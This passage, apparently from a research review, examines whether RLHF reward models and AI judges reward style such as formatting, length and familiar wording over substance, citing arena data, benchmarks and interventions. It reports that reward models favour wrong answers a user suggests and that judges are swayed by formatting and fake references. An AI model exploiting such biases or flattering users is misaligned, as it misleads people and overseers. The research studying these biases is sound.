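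Near-ties do not necessarily cause starvation. In the worked example, style and substance are unrelated, so the average push on the substance weight is 0.10 both at the start of training and after the model has fully learned the style weight. If the better answer is styled in 80% of pairs, learning style first reduces the push from 0.172 to 0.064. Substance then takes longer to learn, although a simple model with ready-made features would still reach the same weights in the end.

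Stopping training before that point can leave a style weight that longer training would have removed. In one simulation by Moya and colleagues, the labels depended only on causal features, but the spurious features were correlated with them. The spurious weights rose above the predicted level, then fell, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the excess to large score differences. The rise and fall also fits a model that learns to rely on a correlated feature early and unlearns it slowly.

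In networks that learn their own features, the effect can last longer. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that networks learned core features, the ones that determine the right answer, more slowly when the spurious features were easier, even with infinite data. The networks also kept the spurious features after they had learned the core ones well. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network whose task is to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. A simpler spurious feature competes with the true rule and eventually suppresses it, and it is certain to dominate when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. Greater depth may not help, since controlled experiments summarised in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found a stronger shortcut bias in deeper networks.

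Near-ties add a difficulty because they make substance a weak predictor of the labels. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, studied this kind of trade-off with images of handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, but its colour was also correlated with the label and was easier to use. Separate noise settings controlled how well each feature predicted the label.

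Marty and colleagues treat learning as compression. A model that uses shape takes more bits to describe than one that uses colour, but it saves some bits on every label it predicts better. Using shape therefore shortens the total description only when there are enough labels for the bits saved to exceed the extra bits. The smaller the advantage of shape, the more data the network needs before it switches from colour. They report that the features their networks used changed with the amount of data as this theory predicts.

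The same calculation for the worked example shows how much near-ties could delay the learning of substance. For a model that already uses style, learning substance as well saves 0.031 bits per pair at a detection rate of 0.2 and 0.536 bits per pair at a rate of 0.8. If recognising substance takes the same number of bits in both cases, the annotator with the lower detection rate has to supply about 17 times as many pairs before the total saving exceeds that number.

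More data helps because it can teach the reward model to use substance. It does not remove the weight on style, since the model that best predicts the choices uses both. Marty and colleagues also describe a case in which more data does harm by making it useful to learn complicated cues that hold only in certain settings. In preference data, these could include the kinds of prompt for which raters prefer bullet points.

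*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) weakened the core feature in photographs of birds by shrinking the birds by 40%, so that the model would rely more on a shortcut. The trained model's answers agreed with the shortcut more often than with the actual type of bird. A shortcut that predicted 95% of the labels influenced the answers more than one that predicted 78%.

These correlations are much stronger than the 62% for style in the worked example, so the comparison with reward models is uncertain. Reward models also start from language models that have already learned a lot about facts, code and arguments, so recognising substance should be much easier for them than for a network trained from scratch. The experiments on images make it plausible that reward models learn style sooner than substance, but they do not show how large the effect is.

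### Do contrasting styles cause larger updates?

The Bradley-Terry loss has a bias of its own, which Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe in *When Distance Distracts*. Before its last layer, a reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers, h. The last layer turns that list into a score. For one pair, the size of the update to this layer is

(1 − σ(r_winner − r_loser)) × ‖h_winner − h_loser‖

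The first factor is the prediction error. The second is the distance between the two representations, which does not depend on whether the model was right. The product of these factors also limits the size of the update to the rest of the network if representations change smoothly as the weights change.

Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly equal prediction errors and found that updates grew with distance within each group. On RewardBench, pairs that test reasoning had the smallest distances and the weakest updates. The two answers in such a pair may differ in little more than one logical error. A refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request differ in both content and style, and these pairs produce large updates.

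If the model's representations reflect formatting, a near-tie between a bulleted answer and a plain paragraph should get a larger update than one between two similar paragraphs. This is an inference, because Xie and colleagues did not test pairs that differ only in style. The label still determines the direction of the update. When near-ties are labelled at random, large updates cancel out just as small ones do, so the distance between representations can speed up the learning of a tie-breaking habit only if the labels already contain one.

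Distance also doesn't necessarily change the final weights, because a model that can match the choice probabilities exactly reaches the same fit regardless of how much influence each pair has. Distance matters when training is short or the model can't fit every kind of pair, and both are likely in practice.

Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, gives distant pairs less influence and close pairs more. It raised accuracy on reasoning pairs by an average of more than 5 percentage points. The results on RM-Bench are more relevant to style, because it varies the style of right and wrong answers. Accuracy fell slightly, from 84.6% to 83.8%, where the better answer had the more elaborate style, and rose from 29.5% to 32.5% where the worse answer did. Both changes are in the direction expected if the model relies less on style, but when the worse answer had the more elaborate style, the corrected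 model still chose it about two thirds of the time.

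## Do annotators and AI judges really break near-ties by style?

The annotator in the worked example misses many differences in substance and tends to choose by style when that happens. A reward model would learn little about style from real preference data if annotators rarely saw near-ties, noticed most differences in substance, or had tastes in style that cancelled out.

### How common are near-ties?

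In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Voters declared a tie in 35% of comparisons between unrelated models, 43% between two sizes of one model generation, and 44% between two versions of one model. RLHF data often pair two answers from a single policy, which are likely to be even more alike than answers from related models.

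*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* counts only decisive votes, leaving out ties. In 17.6% of the Arena model pairs with at least 200 such votes, the stronger model won no more than 60% of the votes. In an arena for AI-written code, 41% of comparisons were this close, even though voters could see what happened when the code ran. But these figures are for pairs of models. Two models can split the vote evenly because each writes the clearly better answer half of the time, so a close vote between models does not necessarily mean many near-ties between answers.

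A judge can also record a tie between answers it is able to tell apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers one at a time from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 67% of pairs tied. The researchers then asked it to compare answers directly, including 3,662 tied pairs in which the reference verdict favoured one answer. GPT-5 could still declare a tie, but it named a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was 78.5% accurate, so most of the ties came from coarse scoring.

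People who are allowed to declare a tie seem to do so for the closest pairs. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 53 people read answers and another 53 listened to them, and both groups rated the answers and chose between them. Readers' ratings of the two answers differed by an average of 41.7 points out of 100 when they named a winner and 3.3 points when they called a tie. A dataset that forces a choice, such as HelpSteer2-Preference, turns such ties into wins and losses.

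### How reliable are choices between close answers?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured noise by having ten participants repeat a total of 75 choices between chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first called one answer "much better", but in only 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better". Choosing at random would give 50%. Because only 29 preferences were slight, the true rate for those could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 74%. The researchers found the slight preferences too inconsistent to use and tested their models only on the strong ones.

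Experts also disagree more about close pairs. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) asked experts to compare long answers from six AI systems, several of which were similar in quality. Agreement was substantially higher when the analysis included only one strong, one medium and one weak system.

In HelpSteer3 the difference is much smaller. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) held back one annotator's judgement on each pair and checked whether it favoured the same answer as the others. Agreement was only 3.65 percentage points higher when the others' preferences were strong than when they were weak. The label "slightly better" may therefore be only a rough guide to which pairs are hard to judge.

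Agreement rates also cannot distinguish a shared view of substance from a shared taste in style. Suppose two annotators like the one in the worked example both see the difference in the same 20% of pairs and choose independently on the rest. If they choose at random on those remaining pairs, they agree on 60% of all pairs. If each picks the styled answer 65% of the time, they agree on 63.6%. A developer could easily mistake the higher agreement for a sign of slightly more careful work.

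*JudgmentBench* (2026) has a similar problem with length. Its researchers generated outputs of deliberately different quality, and annotators chose the better one in 66.9% of comparisons. If annotators chose at random whenever they saw no difference, this would mean they detected the quality difference in about 34% of comparisons. But the better output was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. If annotators who saw no difference picked the longer output 65% of the time, the same result would mean they detected the quality difference in only about 5% of comparisons.

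Some evidence counts against the second reading. Annotators were not significantly more likely to pick the better output when the gap in word count was larger, though they should have been if length strongly attracted them. The researchers also reversed the lengths and asked annotators to judge the pairs again, but caution that rewriting an output to a set length can also change its quality.

### Do raters prefer familiar wording?

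The most direct evidence of a shared bias comes from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which tested for typicality bias, a preference for familiar, predictable text. The researchers expected it because psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful and better.

They used a base model to measure how typical an answer is. A base model is a language model that has been trained to predict text but not trained on human preferences. It gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the text before it. The average logarithm of these probabilities is higher for conventional text than for surprising text.

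The answers came from HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then fitted

log-odds(response A has the higher helpfulness rating) = α × (typicality of A − typicality of B)

This is the Bradley-Terry model with typicality as its only feature. If raters cared only about qualities unrelated to typicality, α would be zero. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Both estimates are far too large to be due to chance.

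In these pairs, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival would win about 59% of the time. This preference is clear but weaker than the 65% in the worked example. At this tie-break rate, style would outweigh substance only at detection rates below about 15%.

Zhang and colleagues treat the correctness rating as the true value of an answer, so they interpret α as a bias. But two responses with equal correctness ratings can still differ in completeness, relevance and clarity, all of which can make an answer more helpful. The ratings are also coarse, so one response may contain an error too small to lower its rating.

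Typicality is not purely a matter of style either. A base model tends to give higher probability to grammatical sentences, text that stays on the subject and, often, true statements. Some of the weight may therefore reward substance that the correctness ratings didn't capture. But if familiar wording made raters think an answer was more correct, matching pairs on those ratings would hide part of the bias.

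The ratings are useful for studying how people break ties because they record what raters perceived, and a near-tie also depends on what the annotator can see. However, the raters rated each answer and the researchers worked out the winner from those ratings, so the raters never chose between two answers themselves. When two answers have equal helpfulness ratings, there is no winner for the regression to predict, so the test provides the least evidence about the closest pairs.

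*Verbalized Sampling* also checked how often five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Across samples of 2,500 pairs from each of four datasets, the rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7% and were lowest for human comparisons of summaries. This shows that preferred answers tend to be more typical, but the comparison did not hold quality constant, so they may have been easier to predict because they were better.

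### What do chatbot arenas show about formatting?

Formatting is easier to measure than typicality because a program can count it. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) counted formatting in responses from Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare two anonymous chatbots. They analysed about 137,000 votes with a clear winner, using only the text visible when the user voted.

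Arenas estimate the influence of style through a method called style control, which adds style features to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds(A wins) = β_A − β_B + γ₁ × Δ₁ + γ₂ × Δ₂ + …

Here β_A and β_B are the general strengths of the two chatbots. Each Δ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as the amount of bold text, measured in standard deviations. The matching γ measures how much that difference changes the odds of winning. Because each chatbot has its own strength, one that always formats heavily and wins often does not by itself raise γ.

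The estimates depend heavily on which other features are in the model. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer is one standard deviation ahead in a feature.

| Feature | Feature alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
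| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The numbers shrink because long answers also tend to have more bold text, headers and lists, so the model splits the effect among these features. In the last column, length itself raises the odds by 8.3% and a more varied vocabulary raises them by 16.8%. The estimate for lists there is too close to zero to count as an effect.

Each feature has a modest influence. If two chatbots are equally strong, raising one's odds of winning by 19% gives it about 54% of votes. An answer one standard deviation ahead in all five formatting features would win about 59%, if the figures in the middle column are right. Zilinskas and colleagues found no reliable sign that the features have more influence in combination than separately.

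These are averages over all decisive votes, including those where one answer was obviously better. If substance decided half of the votes and was unrelated to formatting, the formatted answer would have to win 68% of the other half to reach 59% overall. The analysis also leaves out ties, which would become wins or losses if voters had to choose.

Even modest style effects can considerably change the order of Compar:IA's public leaderboard, which uses style control by default. On July 27, 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

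Style control does not show that formatting caused the votes. The strengths β account for each chatbot's average quality, but not the quality of a particular answer. If a chatbot uses more bold text when it has more to say, part of γ measures completeness. Zilinskas and colleagues say researchers could settle this by randomly changing the formatting of answers while keeping their content the same.

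### Does style matter more when answers are close?

An annotator who uses style only as a last resort should rely on it most when substance is hard to judge, and hardly at all when one answer is clearly better.

The HelpSteer data do not fit a rule in which typicality matters only when answers are equally correct. *Verbalized Sampling* repeated its regression on 28,283 pairs, about a quarter of which had equal correctness ratings, and added the difference in correctness as a second feature. The weight on typicality fell, but only from 0.57 to 0.46 with one base model and from 0.65 to 0.49 with the other. If typicality had mattered only in the pairs with equal ratings, its weight should have dropped to about 0.15 or less. Either raters rewarded familiar wording even when they saw a difference in correctness, or typical answers were better in ways that the correctness rating did not record.

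On Compar:IA, formatting matters less in longer conversations. An extra standard deviation of bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when the user voted after a single question, and with 7.4% higher odds after two or more. Users who have seen several answers from each chatbot have more evidence about substance, so they may rely less on formatting. But users chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different questions or read more carefully from the start.

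Zilinskas and colleagues found that formatting helped the lowest-rated chatbots more than the highest-rated ones. Bold text raised the odds of winning by 20.3% in the lowest-rated group and by 13.5% in the highest-rated. Lists raised the odds by 13.8% in the lowest-rated group and lowered them by 5.4% in the highest-rated. If people miss more of the mistakes that strong models make, style should instead have more influence on votes between strong models. The comparison is hard to interpret because the ratings that define these groups come from the same votes, but it doesn't support the idea that formatting becomes more persuasive as answers improve.

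Bakshi and colleagues report another result that complicates the premise. Decisive votes between very similar models were more one-sided than the Bradley-Terry model predicts, although one would expect them to be close to random. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. For versions of the same model, the log-odds were on average 1.37 times as large as predicted.

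This may be partly because voters could call a tie, which removed many of the pairs they found hardest. When Bakshi and colleagues counted each tie as half a win for both sides, as coin tosses would on average, the multiplier for versions of the same model fell from 1.37 to 1.19. Annotators who have to choose would probably produce noisier results than the Arena votes suggest.

In newer Arena data, votes were also more one-sided between models whose answers had similar wording or formatting, and similarity of meaning had a weaker effect. Bakshi and colleagues explain that when two answers share most of their features, voters compare them on the few that differ. This suggests that differences in style make substance harder to compare, and that some of style's influence comes from voters preferring different styles. A reward model would average out these preferences unless it could predict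 them from the prompt.

### Do AI judges lean the same way?

Developers can replace human annotators with cheaper AI judges. If they use only one, it applies the same preferences to every pair, with no other annotators' opposite preferences to cancel them out.

An early test came close to isolating near-ties. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had one small model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 compared pairs of these answers in both orders, and the researchers counted a win only if it chose the same answer both times. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when it was much longer.

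The longer posts may have been better, so Saito and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with people who judged chatbot conversations. People tended to favour longer responses too, but GPT-4 often agreed with them when they chose the longer response and much less often when they chose the shorter one, so its preference for length was stronger than theirs.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found a much larger gap between people and AI judges when they compared stories by reasoning models, which work through a task before they answer, with stories by other models. Human readers preferred the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time overall, though individual readers differed widely. The AI judges preferred it 98.3% of the time.

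The stories may have differed in more than style, so these are not measured tie-break rates, but they show how much a uniform judge could matter. At a tie-break rate of 0.55, style outweighs substance only if the annotator sees fewer than 9% of differences, while at 0.98 that threshold rises to 49%.

Researchers can test whether style itself changes a verdict by rewriting an answer and asking the judge again. In the preprint *Auditing the Judge*, researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University first collected cases in which an AI judge disagreed with people and looked for features that could explain the disagreement. They then took cases in which the judge and people agreed, rewrote answers to change one feature, and counted how often the judge reversed its choice.

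According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (November 2026), the first stage used 1,830 cases from five public datasets in which people unanimously disagreed with the judge. Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed the most verdicts, 28.6% on average, compared with 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for narrative structure. The list format reversed 39.4% of choices by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In a separate test, changing the length of an answer reversed 36.6% of choices.

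These reversals are stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the answers themselves. Some may still be reasonable, since turning an answer into a comprehensive list can add useful points, and advice on implementation is partly substance. An inconsistent judge might also have reversed some choices without any rewrite.

The test does not single out near-ties. In the second stage, the judge had first agreed with people about which answer was better, so style could overturn choices that matched human judgment. That is worse than using style only to break near-ties. However, the first stage can find only biases that AI judges do not share with people. If both like headings, the method will not detect it.

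*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges on answers altered to target 12 biases and measured their accuracy on the unaltered answers. Capable judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained highly susceptible to several biases. A judge that does well on an ordinary accuracy test can therefore still be easily swayed by presentation.

Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, tested people and AI judges for a bias towards attractive presentation. According to the summary in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), rich formatting and fake references swayed both. Fake references are a particularly clear case because they make an answer look better supported without supporting it.

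### Is it a mistake to prefer the formatted answer?

Readers may have good reasons to prefer formatted answers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite an analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply what they had learned. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that readers tended to rate scientific texts as clearer and more exciting after an AI model had polished them, although in many cases they had no clear preference. If two answers are equally good in substance, it makes sense to choose the one that's easier to read.

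Voters on Compar:IA also seem to take the task into account. Code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13.1% for coding requests and lowered them by 6.1% for writing requests. A preference for formatting regardless of task would not produce this difference. The researchers sorted the requests with a simple keyword method, so the figures are only suggestive.

Formatting may also be a clue to quality. Zilinskas and colleagues compared Compar:IA's ranking with seven tests of AI capability that do not use human votes. Controlling for formatting slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, it fell from 0.717 to 0.703. If the preference for formatting were pure error, the correlations should have risen. None of the changes was statistically clear, but they give no sign that removing the influence of formatting makes the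 votes more accurate.

A reader who cannot judge substance might therefore do better to follow the formatting than to toss a coin. If the styled answer is the better one in 80% of pairs, and the detection and tie-break rates are those from the worked example, an annotator who leans towards style picks the better answer 67% of the time, compared with 60% for one who tosses a coin.

Yet the coin-tosser's labels train the better reward model, if the model can recognise substance. The model trained on the style-follower's choices has the same weights as before, so it gets the other 20% of pairs wrong, where the better answer is the plain one. An annotator who uses a clue can improve the labels and still make the reward model worse, because the model learns to reward the clue itself.

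The dispute is easier to resolve if we separate the annotator's taste from what the reward model learns from it. If two medical answers both give the correct dose, a patient may reasonably choose the one with clear headings. If only the plain answer gave the correct dose, the same patient would choose that one. Preferring headings when both answers are correct doesn't mean the patient would accept a wrong dose to get them, but a reward model that gives each answer a single score can learn that trade-off from many choices between correct answers.

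The weight of style relative to substance can change even when the annotator's taste for style stays the same. In the worked example, one step of style counts as much as 1.19 steps of substance when the annotator notices 20% of the differences, but only 0.15 steps if the same annotator notices 80%.

People's choices can also go against substance. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical questions, found that preferred answers were longer on average and that preference was negatively associated with measures of safety. Both findings held for short and long case descriptions. The study does not prove that length made people overlook dangers, since long answers may differ from short ones in other ways.

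Some readers knowingly give up a little substance for clarity, for example when they prefer a short explanation that leaves out rare exceptions. A reward model should learn that preference. To distinguish it from a choice made because the reader missed a mistake, a developer needs to know whether the reader would make the same choice after learning what the other answer got right.

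## Which stylistic features have been found in trained reward models?

A reward model may not learn annotators' stylistic preferences, so researchers also test trained reward models. They rewrite answers and compare the scores, look for correlations between scores and style, or alter the computation inside the network and check how the rankings change.

### Right and wrong answers in three styles

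*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a test that varies style and substance separately. Every prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, each in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown, the markup behind headings, lists and bold text. GPT-4o wrote almost all of the answers. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several answers to each problem and kept a right one and a wrong one. For factual questions, they prompted the model to put errors into a correct answer, and people checked the result. A fourth group of prompts tests whether a reward model favours refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that sound alarming.

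Each prompt has three versions of a correct answer and three of an incorrect one, which gives nine comparisons. In the normal setting, both answers have the same style. In the easy setting, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the hard setting, the incorrect answer does. A reward model that gave no weight to style would be about equally accurate in all three settings.

In one example, a reward model penalised an error less than it rewarded an extra clause. It gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

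In 2024, 13 of the 20 best models on the benchmark scored below 50% in the hard setting, so they usually ranked the wrong answer higher when it had the more elaborate style. Scores have risen a lot since then. The table combines some of the original results with those of a newer series, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. It also includes a baseline model from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper that reproduces the newer series' scores.

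| Reward model | Year of result | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style relative to substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 1.14 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 2024 | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 0.71 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −0.46 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 0.84 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 0.48 |
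| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 0.30 |
| The same, 40-million-pair version | 2025 | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B with older Skywork data | 2026 | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 1.37 |

The last column is a rough calculation that treats the easy and hard scores like the two win rates in the worked example, so it assumes that style helps in easy pairs as much as it hurts in hard ones. For the 2024 Skywork model, the easy and hard scores have log-odds of 2.09 and −0.14, which gives 0.98 for substance and 1.11 for style. If substance and style add in this way, the normal score should lie halfway between the other two on the log-odds scale. This prediction is accurate to within about 2 percentage points for every model in the table except SOLAR, for which it is 4 points too low. The figures are still crude, because each accuracy is an average over four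 very different kinds of prompt.

The calculation suggests that most of the progress came from better recognition of substance. Between the 2024 Skywork model and its 2025 successor of the same size and family, the style term fell from 1.11 to 0.81, while the substance term rose from 0.98 to 2.67. The older model did worst where errors are hardest to see, with hard-setting accuracy of 28.4% for mathematics and 30.7% for code, although it was right in 95.7% of all safety comparisons.

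A reward model's training data matters more than its date. The Gemma baseline is from 2026, but its researchers trained it on Skywork's older preference data, and it does worse on hard pairs than the 2024 model. For the newer series, Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million pairs and kept 26 million. They required annotators to use a search engine when the choice depended on facts, and to have code run when it depended on whether the code worked. AI judges then labelled many more pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. Searching and running code should raise the worked example's detection rate, though the researchers did not measure it. They kept the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so this loss does not force a reward model to rank style above substance.

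RM-Bench does not completely separate style from substance. GPT-4o made the short versions by summarising the detailed ones, so a detailed wrong answer may contain more true and useful statements than a short right one. Some of the apparent weight on style could therefore be a preference for completeness. In the factual questions, detailed wrong answers are also longer than detailed right ones, averaging 406 tokens against 351, so the normal setting is not quite neutral about length.

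### Removing one kind of formatting at a time

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected answers that contained a feature such as bold text and removed only that feature, producing 200 pairs per feature. They then measured how often a model favoured the original, counting a tie as half a win. A model that ignores the feature should score about 50%.

| Model | Bold | Lists | Exclamation marks | Emojis |
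|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 80.5% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 77.8% | 97.3% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97.0% | 93.5% | 64.3% | 70.5% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 28.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 38.0% | 28.0% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 34.5% | 55.0% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 50.0% | 72.0% | 26.5% |

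The first three models, which compare two answers directly, favoured all four features. The other four, which score each answer separately, agreed much less. Three of them favoured bold text, but three gave lower scores to answers with exclamation marks and three to answers with emojis.

These percentages measure how often a feature raises the score, not by how much. If bold text always added 0.001 points, the bold version would win 100% of the pairs but would almost never outweigh an error. FsfairX's 95.5% could therefore reflect a large weight on bold text or a tiny one. RM-Bench is more informative about size because it tests whether style can outweigh correctness.

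A reward model's stylistic preferences often run in the same direction as those in its training data. In the preference data behind FsfairX, links and an affirmative tone were slightly more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and exclamation marks were slightly less common. The reward model favoured links (64.5%) and an affirmative tone (59.5%) and disfavoured exclamation marks. The formula of Moya and colleagues would predict this pattern.

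Zhang, Xiong and colleagues consider Zephyr's preferences consistent with its training data too, but exclamation marks do not fit this pattern. They were less common in the data's preferred answers (22.5%) than in its rejected ones (24.0%), yet Zephyr favoured them in 72% of pairs. The mean difference for a single feature can mislead when that feature is correlated with others, and Zephyr may also have favoured exclamation marks before its preference training.

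Correcting some biases can leave others in place or make them worse. OffsetBias is FsfairX with extra training on data meant to counter several known biases, though not formatting. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities of an answer separately before combining them, was neutral about lists and nearly neutral about emojis, but favoured bold text in 98% of pairs.

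### Padding, hedging and the style of other models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four more recent reward models, three from the Skywork-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI, as well as an older one based on a network called DeBERTa. They looked at length, expressions of uncertainty, the order of options, agreement with the user and the styles of particular language models. Most of these tests also used rewritten text.

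To test the effect of length, Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The older model picked the correct solution over a wrong one much more often when the correct one was padded. Several of the newer models became less accurate when the correct solution was padded. The researchers suggest that developers overcorrected when they curated data to remove the preference for length.

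This seems to contradict RM-Bench, where the Skywork-V2 models are still more accurate when the correct answer is the elaborate one. The results may differ because the tests define length differently. RM-Bench compares a detailed answer with a summary that leaves things out, whereas the expanded mathematics solutions use 477 words to convey the same content as a shorter solution. A reward model could reward detail and penalise padding. The largest Llama-based Skywork-V2 model fits this description, since it penalised verbose solutions but still tended to score longer answers higher on another benchmark with varied answers.

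All five reward models penalised hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average. The models also scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging is partly substance, because it helps readers judge how far to trust an answer, but the models penalised it even where caution would have been justified.

The researchers also found that the order of options in a multiple-choice question affected the scores. This order is part of the text that the reward model scores, unlike the order in which an annotator reads two answers. The test of agreement used questions whose answers the reward models had ranked correctly without any suggestion from users. When users suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases.

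Fein and colleagues used correlation to test whether reward models respond to the styles of other language models. They took 4,800 answers that 24 language models had written to real users' prompts, and measured how probable each answer was under ten language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. An answer can be probable simply because it is conventional, so for each of the ten models they subtracted the median result of the other nine. The difference measures how typical an answer is of that particular model. They then checked whether the reward rose or fell with this difference.

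The average strength of the correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each of the five reward models. Squaring a correlation roughly measures how much of the variation in the ranking goes along with the feature, which here is about 1%. But every reward model had stronger correlations, between 0.2 and 0.4 in either direction, with the style of some individual language models. These correspond to 4–16% of the variation. The state-of-the-art reward models were no less sensitive than the older one.

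The correlations are weaker evidence of a style weight than the rewrites, because the researchers did not hold quality constant. If one language model writes better answers than another, a good reward model should give higher scores to text that resembles the better model's output. But the correlations can reveal habits of phrasing that nobody has thought to list and remove, such as a favourite way of opening an answer.

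### Switching off formatting inside the network

A reward model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. A single activation rarely corresponds to anything recognisable, because the network mixes many signals together. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which nearly all entries are zero. Each entry, called a feature, tends to respond to something more specific. One feature, for example, responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown. The autoencoder can also convert the features back into activations.

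In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used autoencoder features to reduce the influence of Markdown on a reward model without retraining it. They had a language model write 500 answers in Markdown and then strip out the markup without changing the words. They ran both versions of each answer through the reward model and compared how active each feature was. They ranked the features by how much more active they were for the Markdown version and how consistent that difference was across pairs, then selected the top ten. Whenever the reward model scored a new answer, they set those ten features to zero, converted the rest back into activations and let the network continue.

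Across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on RM-Bench rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points on hard pairs, but fell by 5.1 points on easy pairs and about 1 point on normal pairs. The fall on easy pairs is mostly desirable, since a reward model that had been right because of the formatting can no longer rely on it. The smaller fall on normal pairs, where both answers have the same style, is a drawback, because the features carried some information that helped to judge substance.

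The ten features explain only part of the style weight. Before the change, the six models were 41.9 points more accurate on easy pairs than on hard ones, and afterwards the gap was still 29.5 points. The remaining gap is unsurprising because the method targets Markdown and does not address the difference between short and detailed answers.

A cruder intervention shows why the researchers needed the autoencoder. They directly subtracted the average difference in activations between Markdown and plain answers. The 2024 Skywork model's accuracy on hard pairs rose from 47.3% to 81.5%, but it fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on easy pairs and from 74.9% to 54% on normal pairs. The subtraction had removed much of the model's ability to judge content and left it with a strong preference for plain answers, which the hard-pair result alone would not have revealed.

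Sun, Yu and colleagues got similar results with a Gemma-based reward model. They also tested the method on politeness. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to wrong answers lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66%. The test had only 200 pairs, so the drop amounts to nine of them.

### Fixing the neurons that follow style

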